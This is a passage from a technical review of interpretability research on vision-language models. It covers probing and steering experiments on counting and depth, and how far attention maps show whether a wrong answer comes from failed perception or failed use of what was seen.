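The result is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if they are at right angles. It was close to 0 for two of the probe designs, and higher but still limited for the linear probes. El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the correct count is present but poorly aligned with the directions that determine the answer.

That conclusion needs a baseline, such as the similarity between two true-count probes trained from different starting points. A hidden state has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so two probes can predict the same count with quite different weights. The two probes being compared also shared most of their labels, because Qwen3-VL-8B was right on 67% to 92% of the pictures, depending on the set. A low similarity in that model would be weak evidence of two separate counts.

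### Steering towards the true count

To test for a causal effect, El-Shangiti and colleagues steered InternVL2-1B at the last position of the prompt:

x′ = x + α · RMS(x) · (w_true − w_answer) / ‖w_true − w_answer‖

Here w_true and w_answer are the probe's weights for the true count and for the count the model first gave. RMS(x) is the typical size of the numbers in the hidden state x. InternVL2-1B's hidden states have 896 numbers, so α = 30 makes the push about as long as the state. The researchers tried values of α from 5 to 65.

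On shapes of different colours and forms, accuracy rose from about 27% to nearly 46% at moderate strengths. On two other sets it rose by about 6 to 8 points. At very high strengths the gains disappeared, and on one set accuracy fell below its starting level once α reached about 45. Random directions had no effect at low strength and lowered accuracy at high strength.

The researchers used the true label to choose the direction of this push, so they gave the model the answer. Random directions don't control for that, because they don't point towards any particular count. Pushing towards a randomly chosen wrong count would be more informative. If the model gave that count as often as it gives the correct one when pushed towards it, the experiment would show only that the direction controls which number the model gives, not whether the picture's count was available. Pushing towards the count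 the probe reads, as in the depth study, would avoid the problem.

The formula also gives no direction for pictures where the model counted correctly, because w_true and w_answer are the same. Accuracy can fall below its starting level only if some right answers become wrong, so the formula can't be the whole procedure.

A repair that uses the true label can still test a step after perception. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, had vision-language models write out their reasoning about spatial relations before answering. With the first written claim corrected, five of six models scored 14 to 35 points higher than when they answered directly. The models can evidently use a correct statement once they have it, but this doesn't show that they could have extracted it from the picture.

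### Asking again when a probe detects an error

El-Shangiti and colleagues also developed a correction method that doesn't need the true count. When the error probe predicts a mistake, the model gets the question again with its previous answer and the words "That's definitely wrong." This raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points on average. The largest gain was for InternVL2-4B on one set, from 34.6% to 50.2%.

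Most of that gain came from asking again. Repeating the question for every picture raised the same model's score to 50.9%, and repeating it for a random selection of the same size raised it to 45.7%. Across the four sets and a benchmark of photographs, asking again about every picture did at least as well as using the error probe in 8 of 20 comparisons. The probe was most useful for InternVL2-1B, which often changed correct answers when told they were wrong.

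The second prompt adds no information about the picture, so the corrected answers are some evidence of what the models could recover. But the prompt does rule out one number, and a random guess among the other eight would be right 12.5% of the time. InternVL2-1B corrected between 8% and 17% of the errors that the probes caught, which is about chance. Qwen3-VL-8B corrected 25% to 61%, but some of those corrections could come from moving to a neighbouring number, if most of its first answers were off by one.

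### How the two repairs compare

The depth repair is a better test than the counting repair of whether the model had the information. It uses a direction taken from the model's own readout and pushes at the objects, so the change must pass through many layers before it affects the answer. The same push at the answer position had little effect. The counting repair pushes towards a known answer at the answer position. The steering was tested on only one small model, using drawn shapes.

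The depth direction was also specific to the fact in question, whereas Nooralahzadeh and colleagues averaged their direction over many different colours and gained at most 3.8 points from it.

### What a failed repair leaves undecided

If trying to strengthen the correct information doesn't repair the answer, the information may be missing, or the model may be unable to use it. The researchers may also have chosen the wrong direction, layer, position or strength for the intervention. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* describes its negative results as "intervention failures, not evidence that the depth trace is absent".

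The wrong direction is a real possibility even when a probe is nearly perfect. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions in three text models:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average hidden states of two classes, such as true and false statements, Σ describes how the states vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that avoids this variation and separates the classes well, and increasing λ moves it toward the plain difference between the averages. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for probing, when steering directions were compared at the same side effect on unrelated text. The depth study found the reverse in Qwen3-VL-8B, where the probe's direction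 worked much better. Neither choice is reliably better, so a failure with one direction doesn't rule out success with another.

Strengthening the correct information can also fail because it is done in the wrong place. In the counting model studied in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, a probe could read the count from the token that summarises the picture with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing that token changed the prediction only in the final layers.

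Some edits succeed in one model and fail in another. Liao and colleagues tried to correct camera-relative questions about front and back, which Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly 21% of the time. Editing along the probe's direction did not improve accuracy, while rotating the state by 180 degrees raised it to 77%. Since each question had two options, reversing every answer would have given 79%, so the rotation may have done little more than swap the answers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only an edit with trained parameters worked well, and in Pixtral-12B, none of the nine methods restored the right answers.

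In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen2.5-7B, working from text, recognised 65 of 144 urgent medical cases, although a probe separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98. The best steering corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had recognised. They conclude that the model encodes knowledge that it doesn't use in its answers.

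The gap between the probe and the model is probably smaller than it looks. The answers were scored by keywords, and a better scoring method raised the share of recognised cases from 45% to 73%. The probe may also have had an easier task than the model. Half of the cases were written by doctors, and 132 in 200 of these were urgent. The other half were real patient messages, and 12 in 200 of these were urgent. A classifier that knew only which collection a case came from would therefore predict urgency with an AUROC of 0.83.

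A failed intervention is more informative if the same intervention has worked elsewhere. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) had no such positive control. Steering towards an intended action succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction, so the paper limits its conclusion to the interventions it tested.

In *CARD*, Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026) showed vision-language models a game in which two characters hold gates open for a third, and asked what a character had seen and what it should do next. They then pushed the models' activations along a direction for what the character had seen. The first question served as a positive control, and its answers shifted by 15 points in Qwen2-VL and 33 in Gemma-4. Answers about the next action shifted by 0 and 5 points. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the models represent what the character saw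 but don't use it to choose an action.

Their control covers only the first question. A direction fitted for the action question itself also shifted the action answers by 0 points in both models, so no push had much effect on those answers. The models gave nearly the same action answer every time, and a push could have moved the margin a long way without changing the answer.

For the blue banana, researchers could first try the push on an object with no usual colour, such as a blue cup. If the push raises the margin of "blue" for the cup but leaves it unchanged for the banana, the direction and strength of the push are probably not the problem. If the probe also reads "blue" from the banana's image tokens, the later layers most likely use colour less when the object is a banana.

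## Do models look at the right place when they answer wrongly?

An attention map shows which parts of a picture a model gives most weight to as it answers. If a model calls a blue banana yellow while the map is brightest over the banana, the model may have seen the blue and misreported it. Several studies have found such maps with wrong answers, but their interpretations differ.

### How researchers make and score a map

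Each attention head computes three vectors for every position: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that position i gives to position j is

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over all the positions that i can draw on. The weights add up to 1. The head then uses them to mix the value vectors:

o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

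To draw an attention map, researchers usually take the attention weights from the answer position to the image tokens and arrange them as a picture. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, so its map is a 24 by 24 grid. Each head in each layer has its own map, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 maps for each answer position. Most studies average over the heads in a layer, then pick one layer or average over several.

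Scoring a map requires a box that people have drawn around the evidence. The simplest score is the share of the image's attention that falls inside the box, but a large box gets a large share by chance. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, correct for this:

attention ratio = attention inside the evidence box / average attention inside boxes of the same size

A ratio of 1 means no preference for the evidence. Some patches attract attention whatever the question, so the researchers first divide each patch's attention weight by the weight it gets when they prompt the model only for a general description.

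*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses AUROC to measure how well attention weights separate the patches that show the evidence from the rest. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the AUROC averaged 0.84 over all layers and 0.92 over the best four, which lie between layers 14 and 19. Patching by Vankadaru and DuTell shows evidence starting to reach the answer position at about the same depth, so the attention maps probably reflect a real transfer of information.

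### Similar maps for right and wrong answers

This finding predates today's models. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to answer questions about photographs and compared its attention maps with records of where people looked when answering the same questions. The average rank correlation was 0.32 when the network was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. People who saw the maps tended to expect a right answer whenever the map highlighted the relevant object. They correctly predicted whether the network would be right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for people who saw no map.

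Zhang and colleagues found much the same in four vision-language models, using 4,370 questions from the TextVQA benchmark about text in photographs. The attention ratio was clearly above 1 in most layers and about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

*Seeing but Not Believing* extends this to newer models, using questions for which people had marked the evidence. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first layer spreads its attention almost evenly over the picture, and layers 6 to 11 give the picture little attention. Layers 16 to 26 concentrate on a few patches, usually those with the evidence. Across the models, the deeper layers on average gave the evidence far more attention than the rest of the picture, even when the answer was wrong. But that average can be high even if the attention map misses the evidence in a fair share of cases.

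In *R3Sieve*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead counted individual errors on V-Star, a benchmark of 191 questions about small objects in high-resolution photographs. They counted an error as covered if, in at least one layer, the most attended tenth of the picture included at least half of each relevant object and attention met two minimum levels. By this criterion, 28 of 35 errors were covered for Qwen3-VL-4B and 31 of 33 for Qwen3-VL-8B. It is generous, because passing in any one of 36 layers was enough. Applying it to irrelevant objects of the same size would show how often a region passes by chance.

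Other recent work mostly agrees. In *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026), the attention curves for right and wrong answers nearly coincide across the layers, and the curve for wrong answers is sometimes higher. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026), which studies models that read text from images, reports a modest gap in some models, but even those models attend much more to the evidence than to the rest of the image when they answer wrongly. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found an attention map focused tightly on the right object in about 15% of 100 failures by LLaVA-1.5, though whether a sharply focused map predicts a right answer is a separate question.

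### Right region, wrong coordinates

Some models can zoom in on part of a picture by writing the coordinates of a box. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ConFoThinking*, studied cases where Qwen3-VL-8B wrote a box that barely overlapped the true one and then answered wrongly. In the middle layers, attention was higher in the true box than in the one the model wrote, but in the late layers this reversed. A second model, Pixel Reasoner, showed the same pattern.

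The map is more relevant to this kind of error than to a wrong colour, because the model got the location wrong. Wu and colleagues conclude that the middle layers capture the right place and that attention drifts as the model writes the box's coordinates. But if the wrong box contains a similar object, the middle layers may still have been comparing candidates. It would help to copy the middle-layer states into another run and see whether the box moves.

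### Studies that find a difference

Ou, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Really See It*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that models focus poorly on the relevant object and that this causes many of their errors. They measured the average attention per patch on the object, divided it by the average over the whole picture to get a ratio x, and converted that into a score. Their formula simplifies to

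score = x² / (1 + x²)

A score of 0.5 means no preference for the object. Scores were low in every model tested, and models with higher scores tended to be more accurate.

Much of the disagreement comes from how attention was measured. The measurements came from the final layer, which may be too late to matter, since in LLaVA-1.5 the evidence has already reached the answer position by then. They were also averaged over every token the model wrote while reasoning, and many of those tokens have nothing to do with the picture.

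Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, show that a model's attention to the relevant object depends heavily on the token at which it is measured. In a few selected heads of Qwen3.5-4B, they compared attention to the object with attention to a background area of the same size. At words that stated a visual fact, such as an object's name, the object received 72% to 77% of the total attention to the two areas. At the word that gave the final answer, it received 50%, the same as the background.

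Zhang and colleagues compare right and wrong answers from the same model, whereas Ou and colleagues compare the average scores of different models, and a better model may both focus better and answer better for unrelated reasons. Ou and colleagues also use GQA, whose questions often involve several objects in a busy scene, while in TextVQA the evidence is usually one piece of text.

To test whether attention to the relevant region affects accuracy, Ou and colleagues scaled it down in Qwen3-VL-8B on 100 GQA questions. Accuracy was 14% with normal attention, 11% with half, 10% with a tenth and 3% with none. The model evidently needs some access to the region. But cutting attention by 90% reduced the number of right answers by only four, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that slightly too little attention causes most errors.

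They also trained models with a reward for attending to the right region. Qwen3-VL-8B's average over nine benchmarks rose from 59.6% to 64.0%, compared with 60.9% after training with a reward for right answers. The largest gain, 12 points, was on a mathematics benchmark. On V-Star, where finding a small object matters most, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 82.2%, a gain of two questions. This pattern makes it doubtful that the training helped mainly by getting the model to look in the right place.

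Wang and colleagues have better evidence that wrong answers are associated with less attention to the relevant part of the image. On V-Star, only 17 of the 576 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave that part more than 5% of their image attention, so averaging over all heads can hide differences in those few. The five heads they examined gave it 22.1% of their image attention when the answer was right and 11.0% when it was wrong. Accuracy was 63.4% in the quarter of questions where this share was lowest and 90.7% in the quarter where it was highest.

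Object size could explain part of that difference, because a larger object gets a larger share and is also easier to recognise. But a difference remained in Qwen3.5-4B when Wang and colleagues divided the share by the size of the box. The median was 2.56 times the even share for right answers and 1.44 times for wrong ones. Predicting which answers were right from this ratio gave an AUROC of 0.66, so the two groups still overlapped a great deal.

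| Study | Where the attention comes from | Heads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Start of the answer, each layer | Average of all | Similar for right and wrong answers |
| Cao and colleagues | End of the prompt, any layer | Average of all | Covers the evidence in 80–94% of errors |
| Ou and colleagues | All generated tokens, last layer | Average of all | Low in all models, higher in more accurate ones |
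| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Answer position, late layers | Five selected | 22.1% for right answers, 11.0% for wrong ones |

The choice of layer is also a problem. For each question, Wu and colleagues found the layer of Qwen3-VL-8B that attended most to the evidence. Layer 22 was the most common, but it ranked first for only 19.3% of the questions, so an attention map from any fixed layer will often miss the layer where attention to the evidence is strongest.

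Two other studies also find less attention to the evidence when models fail. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) found that on POPE, 13.1% of the attention between patches involved the relevant objects when answers were right, and 4.2% when they were wrong. Small objects may again explain some of this difference. In *Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, attention to the correct option had a correlation of 0.34 with success. When models chose wrongly, they attended about equally to the option they chose and the correct one, so an attention map of such an error would highlight both.

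### From attending to perceiving

Zhang and colleagues and *Seeing but Not Believing* made nearly the same observation, that a model can attend to the right place and still answer wrongly, but drew opposite conclusions from it. Zhang and colleagues infer that the model cannot make out the details, which would be a perception error. *Seeing but Not Believing* treats attention to the evidence as a sign that the model has perceived it, and concludes that the model fails to use it, which would be a reporting error.

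An attention map can't show whether the error comes from perception or from reporting, because it shows only the weights a_ij. The head's output also depends on the value vectors v_j, which the map leaves out. For example, a head could give 30% of its weight to the banana's patches in two runs and produce identical maps, even though the patches' value vectors encode blue in one run and the encoder has lost the colour in the other.

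A network could easily locate the right object without having information about the property that the question asks about, because attention weights depend on how well the query matches the keys. When the question mentions a banana, a key that encodes "banana" is enough to attract attention, even if information about the banana's colour has been lost.

Removing the evidence shows more directly whether it contributed to the answer. For 115 V-Star questions about attributes, Cao and colleagues greyed out the relevant object and measured how much Qwen3-VL-4B's margin for the right answer fell. They compared this with the fall when they greyed out an equal area elsewhere in the image. Greying out the object reduced the margin by an average of 13.3 logits more across all the questions, but only 1.5 more on the 15 that the model had originally answered wrongly. These figures imply an average difference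 of about 15 logits on the other 100.

In the failures, the object usually pushed the model slightly towards the right answer. Some of the gap comes from how the questions are grouped, because a model is more likely to fail where the object contributes little. The experiment doesn't show why the push was weak. The image tokens may have encoded the attribute poorly, or later layers may have made little use of a good encoding.

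### Cropping to the evidence

Cropping the picture around the evidence and enlarging it gives the model more detail. Zhang and colleagues did this for TextVQA, using human-drawn boxes around the answer, and gave each model both the crop and the original picture. They called an answer small if it covered less than 0.5% of the picture and large if it covered at least 5%. The table shows percentage accuracy without and with the crop.

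| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1 → 55.8 | 19.6 → 52.0 | 36.3 → 45.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 21.8 → 69.6 | 30.6 → 61.6 | 45.3 → 53.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4 → 70.0 | 47.7 → 65.4 | 50.7 → 57.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4 → 70.4 | 65.1 → 75.5 | 68.6 → 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 → 75.6 | 72.8 → 81.3 | 69.2 → 71.7 |

Lost detail is a natural explanation for the large gains on small text. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks the picture and divides it into 576 patches, so an answer that covers less than 0.5% of the picture has an area of fewer than three patches. In one of the paper's examples, BLIP-2 reads "moma" as "ama", as one would expect if it had found the word but couldn't make out all the letters.

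But the crop also shows the model where the answer is and repeats it in many more image tokens. Either could help even if the original tokens contained enough detail. Small text also competes with more of the picture for the model's attention, so pointing it out might help most.

The crop can instead be based on the model's own attention. This raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 47.8% to 55.2% on TextVQA and from 42.4% to 62.3% on V-Star. For V-Star, however, the researchers first cut each picture into blocks and computed attention for each block separately. With a single attention map of the whole shrunken picture, accuracy reached only 47.6%. The ordinary map evidently often failed to locate very small objects.

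Cropping is not a general remedy either. Vankadaru and DuTell found that crops usually made open models less likely to answer from the picture when it contradicted their expectations.

### Highlighting without adding detail

If a model already has the detail but makes poor use of it, making the evidence stand out should be enough. *Seeing but Not Believing* tests this by darkening everything else. The researchers used 100 examples to find the tenth of a model's layers whose maps matched the evidence best. For a new picture they averaged those layers' maps, smoothed the result and changed each pixel as follows:

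new pixel = (α + (1 − α) · e) · old pixel

Here e is the smoothed attention score and α is 0.5, so a pixel with a score of 0 keeps half its brightness. The model then answers from the altered picture.

Across eight models and four benchmarks about text in images, the share of exactly right answers rose by 5.7 points on average. The largest gain, from 38.5% to 49.6%, was for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Because of memory problems, the researchers altered the pictures for the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models using the attention of Qwen2.5-VL-7B instead of the models' own, so the gains in these models can't show that they had found the evidence themselves. The other four models, from the Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 families, gained 5.5 points on average.

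The researchers also changed the prompt for the altered pictures, telling the models to use only words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region. That instruction alone could raise the score on benchmarks where the answer is usually text in the picture. In a separate test, a general instruction to focus on the evidence changed accuracy by less than a point, but it didn't tell the models to use only words from the picture. Running the new prompt on unaltered pictures would show whether it raises the score by itself.

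Cao and colleagues compared highlighting and close-ups on the same questions. For the 115 attribute questions, they highlighted the object by blurring the background and leaving the object's pixels unchanged, added close-ups of the object, or did both. Qwen3-VL-4B's correct answers are shown below.

| | Original background | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| No close-up | 100 | 108 |
| Close-up of the object | 112 | 113 |

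Blurring the background added no detail, but it produced a net gain of 8 correct answers out of the 15 that had been wrong. For those questions, the original image contained enough information, and the background got in the way. The close-up gained four more, which may be because it added detail or because it showed more clearly where to look. The numbers are small, and the gain from blurring narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

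Even if highlighting the object leads the model to answer correctly, the original error wasn't necessarily in reporting. The vision encoder processes the altered picture, and each patch's features depend partly on the patches around it. Darkening or blurring the background may therefore improve the encoder's features for the object, in which case the highlight corrected a perception error.

### Removing image tokens after the encoder

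Wang and colleagues avoided that problem by letting the encoder process the whole picture and then deleting image tokens before they reached the language model. Qwen3.5-4B answered 60.7% of 524 questions correctly with only the tokens from the evidence box, 60.1% with all the tokens, and 38.0% with only the tokens from an equal area elsewhere. They conclude that the encoder preserves the evidence and that the model's difficulty is in selecting it.

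The first conclusion is well supported for the questions the model can answer, but the second is harder to accept for this model. If poor selection caused most of its errors, giving it only the right tokens should have corrected many of them. Instead, overall accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.5% on V-Star, perhaps because some questions need the surroundings, and rose only from 46.5% to 51.1% on the other benchmark.

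The results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B fit the claim better. On 499 computer-drawn scenes with small objects, keeping only the evidence tokens raised accuracy by 16.8 points. This edit couldn't add visual information, so the original tokens must have contained enough to answer many of the questions the model had failed. Re-encoding a crop of the evidence raised accuracy by 27.7 points. Apparently, some of the model's errors on these scenes came from unused information, and others from information that the first encoding didn't supply in a usable form.

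Highlighting can also fail to help when the model already has the visual information. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Ignorance of MLLMs*, paired a direct question about each picture with a misleading one about the same content. LLaVA-1.6-7B got the misleading question wrong in 34% of the pairs where it had answered the direct one correctly, which suggests that it usually had the visual information it needed but was misled by the wording. Masking the parts of the picture that received little attention raised the share of pairs with both answers right from 47.1% to only 47.6%.

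## How far can an attention map be trusted as evidence?

Researchers use attention maps to support three claims: that a bright patch influenced the answer, that a sharply focused map means the answer is probably right, and that the map shows whether an error came from perception or from reporting. The first claim is sometimes true but has to be tested in each case. Most of the evidence goes against the second. The third fails because a map doesn't show what the patches contain.

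### The dispute over text models

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the first claim on networks that classify text or answer questions about it. One network rated a film review as negative and gave much of its attention to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace then moved the attention to other words, mainly "was", and the output stayed the same. The two maps would lead a reader to blame different words for the same rating.

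They also compared attention with two direct measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word, and how much the output changes when the word is left out. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the gradient averaged 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. On a set of newsgroup posts, it was about 0.1.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied to Jain and Wallace that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights by hand, one text at a time, without showing that a trained network would produce such weights. So they trained networks to make nearly the same predictions with different attention, and gave both the original and the altered weights to a simpler classifier that saw each word on its own. On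 film reviews, this classifier had an F1 score of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the altered ones. The original weights evidently contained information about which words matter, although on one of the four datasets the altered weights did just as well.

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation result, which is the more important one for diagnosing errors. If attention agrees only weakly with importance, a map that is bright over a banana doesn't show that the banana affected the answer. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants to know which inputs mattered should use methods designed to measure that.

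The likely reasons for the mismatch also apply to vision-language models, though the exact correlations probably don't, because most of these networks were small and recurrent, with a single attention layer.

### A small weight can contribute more

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output as

y_i = Σ_j a_ij f(x_j)

Here f(x_j) is the value vector of position j after the head's output weights have transformed it. An attention map shows only the weight a_ij. In BERT, the markers that separate sentences get large weights, but their transformed vectors are short, so they add little. The rank correlation between a marker's weight and the length of its transformed vector was −0.69. For ordinary words it was −0.06, so their weights are less misleading but still don't indicate vector length.

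In an invented example, a head gives 60% of its attention to a patch of wall, 20% to a patch of blue banana, and the rest to the question. Each transformed vector has two numbers. The first has no effect on the margin of "blue" over "yellow", and the second raises it.

| Patch | Weight | Transformed vector | Weight × vector | Length | Added to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.6 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0 |
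| Banana | 0.2 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The wall is three times as bright on the map, but the banana contributes more. Kobayashi and colleagues measure the length of the weighted vector, which gives the right order here. If the wall's vector were (3, 0), though, its weighted length would be 1.8, and this method would rank the wall above the banana even though the wall added nothing to the margin. To measure the effect on a particular answer, researchers also need the vector's direction, and later layers may still change that effect.

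### A patch can hold information from elsewhere

An image token's state contains information from other patches as well as its own, because the vision encoder mixes information between patches and the language model's layers mix it further. A patch of wall that is bright in the attention map could therefore supply information about the banana, and the banana could influence the answer through surrounding patches even if its own patch is dark.

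Jain and Wallace's results suggest that attention matches the gradient less closely when a network mixes information between words. In their main networks, each word's state also depended on the words around it. On film reviews, the correlation between attention and the gradient was 0.37 in those networks and about 0.65 in a simpler version that encoded each word separately.

### Bright patches that barely matter

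Some image patches, called attention sinks, attract attention whatever the question is. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention maps for the words "knife" and "cup" were bright over the same irrelevant patches, mostly in the background. Language models also have sinks in text, such as the marker that opens the input.

At a sink, a few numbers in the hidden state become extremely large. In LLaVA-1.5-7B they are numbers 1415 and 2533, so Kang and colleagues identify sinks with the score

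φ(x) = max(|x[1415]|, |x[2533]|) / RMS(x)

RMS(x) is the typical size of the numbers in the state. A token counts as a sink if its score is at least 20. Stopping the text positions from attending to the sink patches hardly changed performance, while blocking the same number of random patches lowered it considerably. As with BERT's separators, the sinks' weighted vectors were short.

In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of detecting image patches that act as attention sinks in ten models. The only one that worked was measuring how closely an image token's key matches that of the language model's own text sink. When they removed the match, the attention went back to the text sink and the models' answers stayed the same. One explanation, first proposed for BERT, is that when an attention head has no useful information to collect,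 it puts its weight on a token that adds very little. In a vision-language model, some of that weight apparently goes to image patches.

Other sinks do contain useful information. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) finds that sinks formed in the vision encoder significantly affect the output. Decoding these tokens into words tended to give the name of the main object, such as "cat" or "person". *Let ViT Speak* (2026) suggests that the first image token in its own model may collect information about the whole picture, because every later text token can attend to it. These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Kang and colleagues, who identified sinks by values that become large in the language model. But researchers can't assume that a bright patch in an empty corner is irrelevant.

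In 2023, Timothée Darcet and colleagues proposed adding a few extra tokens, called registers, to vision encoders so that they would stop storing information about the whole picture in background patches. The encoders stored it in the registers instead, and their attention maps became cleaner. Registers belong to no patch, so if a language model receives them too, the map can't show its attention to them.

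Researchers can spot attention sinks by comparing the map with one for an unrelated question. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues made a similar comparison using a general prompt.

### The choice of layer and head

*SAGE* (2026) compares attention maps for different prompts about the same picture. In the early and final layers, attention fell on nearly the same regions whatever the prompt, so a map from the last layer may mostly show attention sinks. Attention in the middle layers varied much more with the prompt.

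Averaging over heads can also hide the ones that matter. Suppose one head in a layer of 32 gives the banana 60% of its attention and the other 31 give it 1% each. The average is below 3%. Kang and colleagues looked for heads that give at least a fifth of their attention to the picture and put most of that on patches other than sinks. These heads usually focused on the object in question. Moving attention from sinks to other patches in these heads raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE from 84.8% to 85.9%. Making the same change in every head left the model unable to answer.

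The colour scale can mislead too. Most maps show the patch with the most attention at full brightness, whether the head gives the picture 40% of its attention or only 2%.

### Covering what the map highlights

If an attention map shows what influenced the answer, covering the parts of the picture where the map is brightest should often change the answer. *AnswerMap* (2026) tests this with Qwen3-VL-4B on questions the model had answered correctly. It divides each picture into 64 cells, turns eight of them grey and repeats the question. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed.

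| Basis for choosing the eight cells | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| Attention combined across layers | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Attention in the best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Occlusion | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 |

Occlusion greys out one cell at a time and records how much the answer changes. AnswerMap's own method shows the model one horizontal or vertical strip of the picture and asks whether it contains what the question is about. The score for a cell is the probability of "yes" for its row times the probability for its column:

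M_ij = p_i(row) · p_j(column)

On TextVQA, attention identified influential cells about twice as often as chance, but on GQA it did no better than chance. The comparison may somewhat understate how well attention works, because the researchers chose the best layer on a different benchmark and did not remove attention sinks. The test also favors occlusion because both grey out cells in the same way.

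An attention map made in the usual way can evidently be informative in one model and nearly useless in another. When researchers asked Qwen3-VL-4B to point at an object, the best attention layer ranked that spot above a random cell only 38% of the time. The best layer in the 8-billion-parameter version did so 63% of the time. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention in the best layers separated the evidence from other patches well.

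*GLIMPSE* (2025) also includes maps of where people looked. Removing the highest-ranked patches reduced the model's confidence in its answer faster when the ranking came from these maps than when it came from the model's raw attention (scores of 0.59 to 0.85 versus 0.72 to 0.90, where lower is better). Where people look may therefore be a better guide to the parts of a picture that matter than the model's attention weights.

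An attention map can be much more trustworthy if the model is trained to use attention to select evidence. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a model with a component trained to pick out relevant regions. Masking the regions this component attended to most lowered accuracy on V-Star from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%. This is strong evidence that the component's map shows regions the model relies on, but the result doesn't apply to ordinary attention heads, which aren't trained to select evidence.

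### Does a focused map mean a right answer?

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* tests the second claim on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. The researchers averaged the attention over all heads and all tokens of the answer, then measured the shape of the map in two ways. One was spatial entropy,

H = −Σ_s m_s log m_s

where m_s is patch s's share of the attention on the picture. Entropy is low when a few patches get most of the attention. The other measure was the number of separate bright areas beyond the first.

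The shape of an averaged attention map barely predicts whether the model's answer is right. On 3,090 questions, the correlation with a right answer was −0.012 for the map's entropy and 0.001 for its number of bright areas. The intervals around these figures exclude any correlation stronger than about 0.05.

On POPE alone, which always asks about a particular object, the shape of the attention map predicted correctness with an AUROC of just 0.501 to 0.505, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Testing POPE separately matters because combining different kinds of question could have hidden a relationship between the map's shape and correctness. A focused map may help when a model has to find a chair, but there is no reason to focus on one spot when the question is whether the day is rainy. In LLaVA-1.5, about 22% of right answers came with scattered attention, mostly for questions about the whole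 scene.

Averaging over heads is a more serious limitation. When the researchers selected the heads that contributed most directly to the answer, attention features explained 8% of the variation in correctness for PaliGemma (a correlation of about 0.28), but less than 1% for the other two models. The researchers also measured how focused the map was, not whether it focused on the right object. Wang and colleagues found that how much a few selected heads attend to the evidence predicts correct answers to some extent.

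A classifier trained on LLaVA-1.5's attention maps from all 32 layers predicted whether the model's answers on POPE were right with an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.956 for a probe on the hidden states of the best layer. So attention contains some information about correctness, but in a pattern too complicated for someone to see by looking at a map.

The probe's lead over the attention classifier (0.956 against 0.725) depends on the choice of layer. A linear probe on LLaVA's final hidden state scored 0.620, worse than the attention classifier. The probes' advantage was also smaller on other benchmarks. For PaliGemma, the model's confidence in its answer was a better predictor than the probe on VQAv2 (0.892 against 0.795) and TextVQA (0.859 against 0.806). Across three models and four benchmarks, the probe beat confidence in 7 of 12 comparisons. Even a probe that predicts correctness very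 accurately doesn't show that the hidden states contain the right answer.

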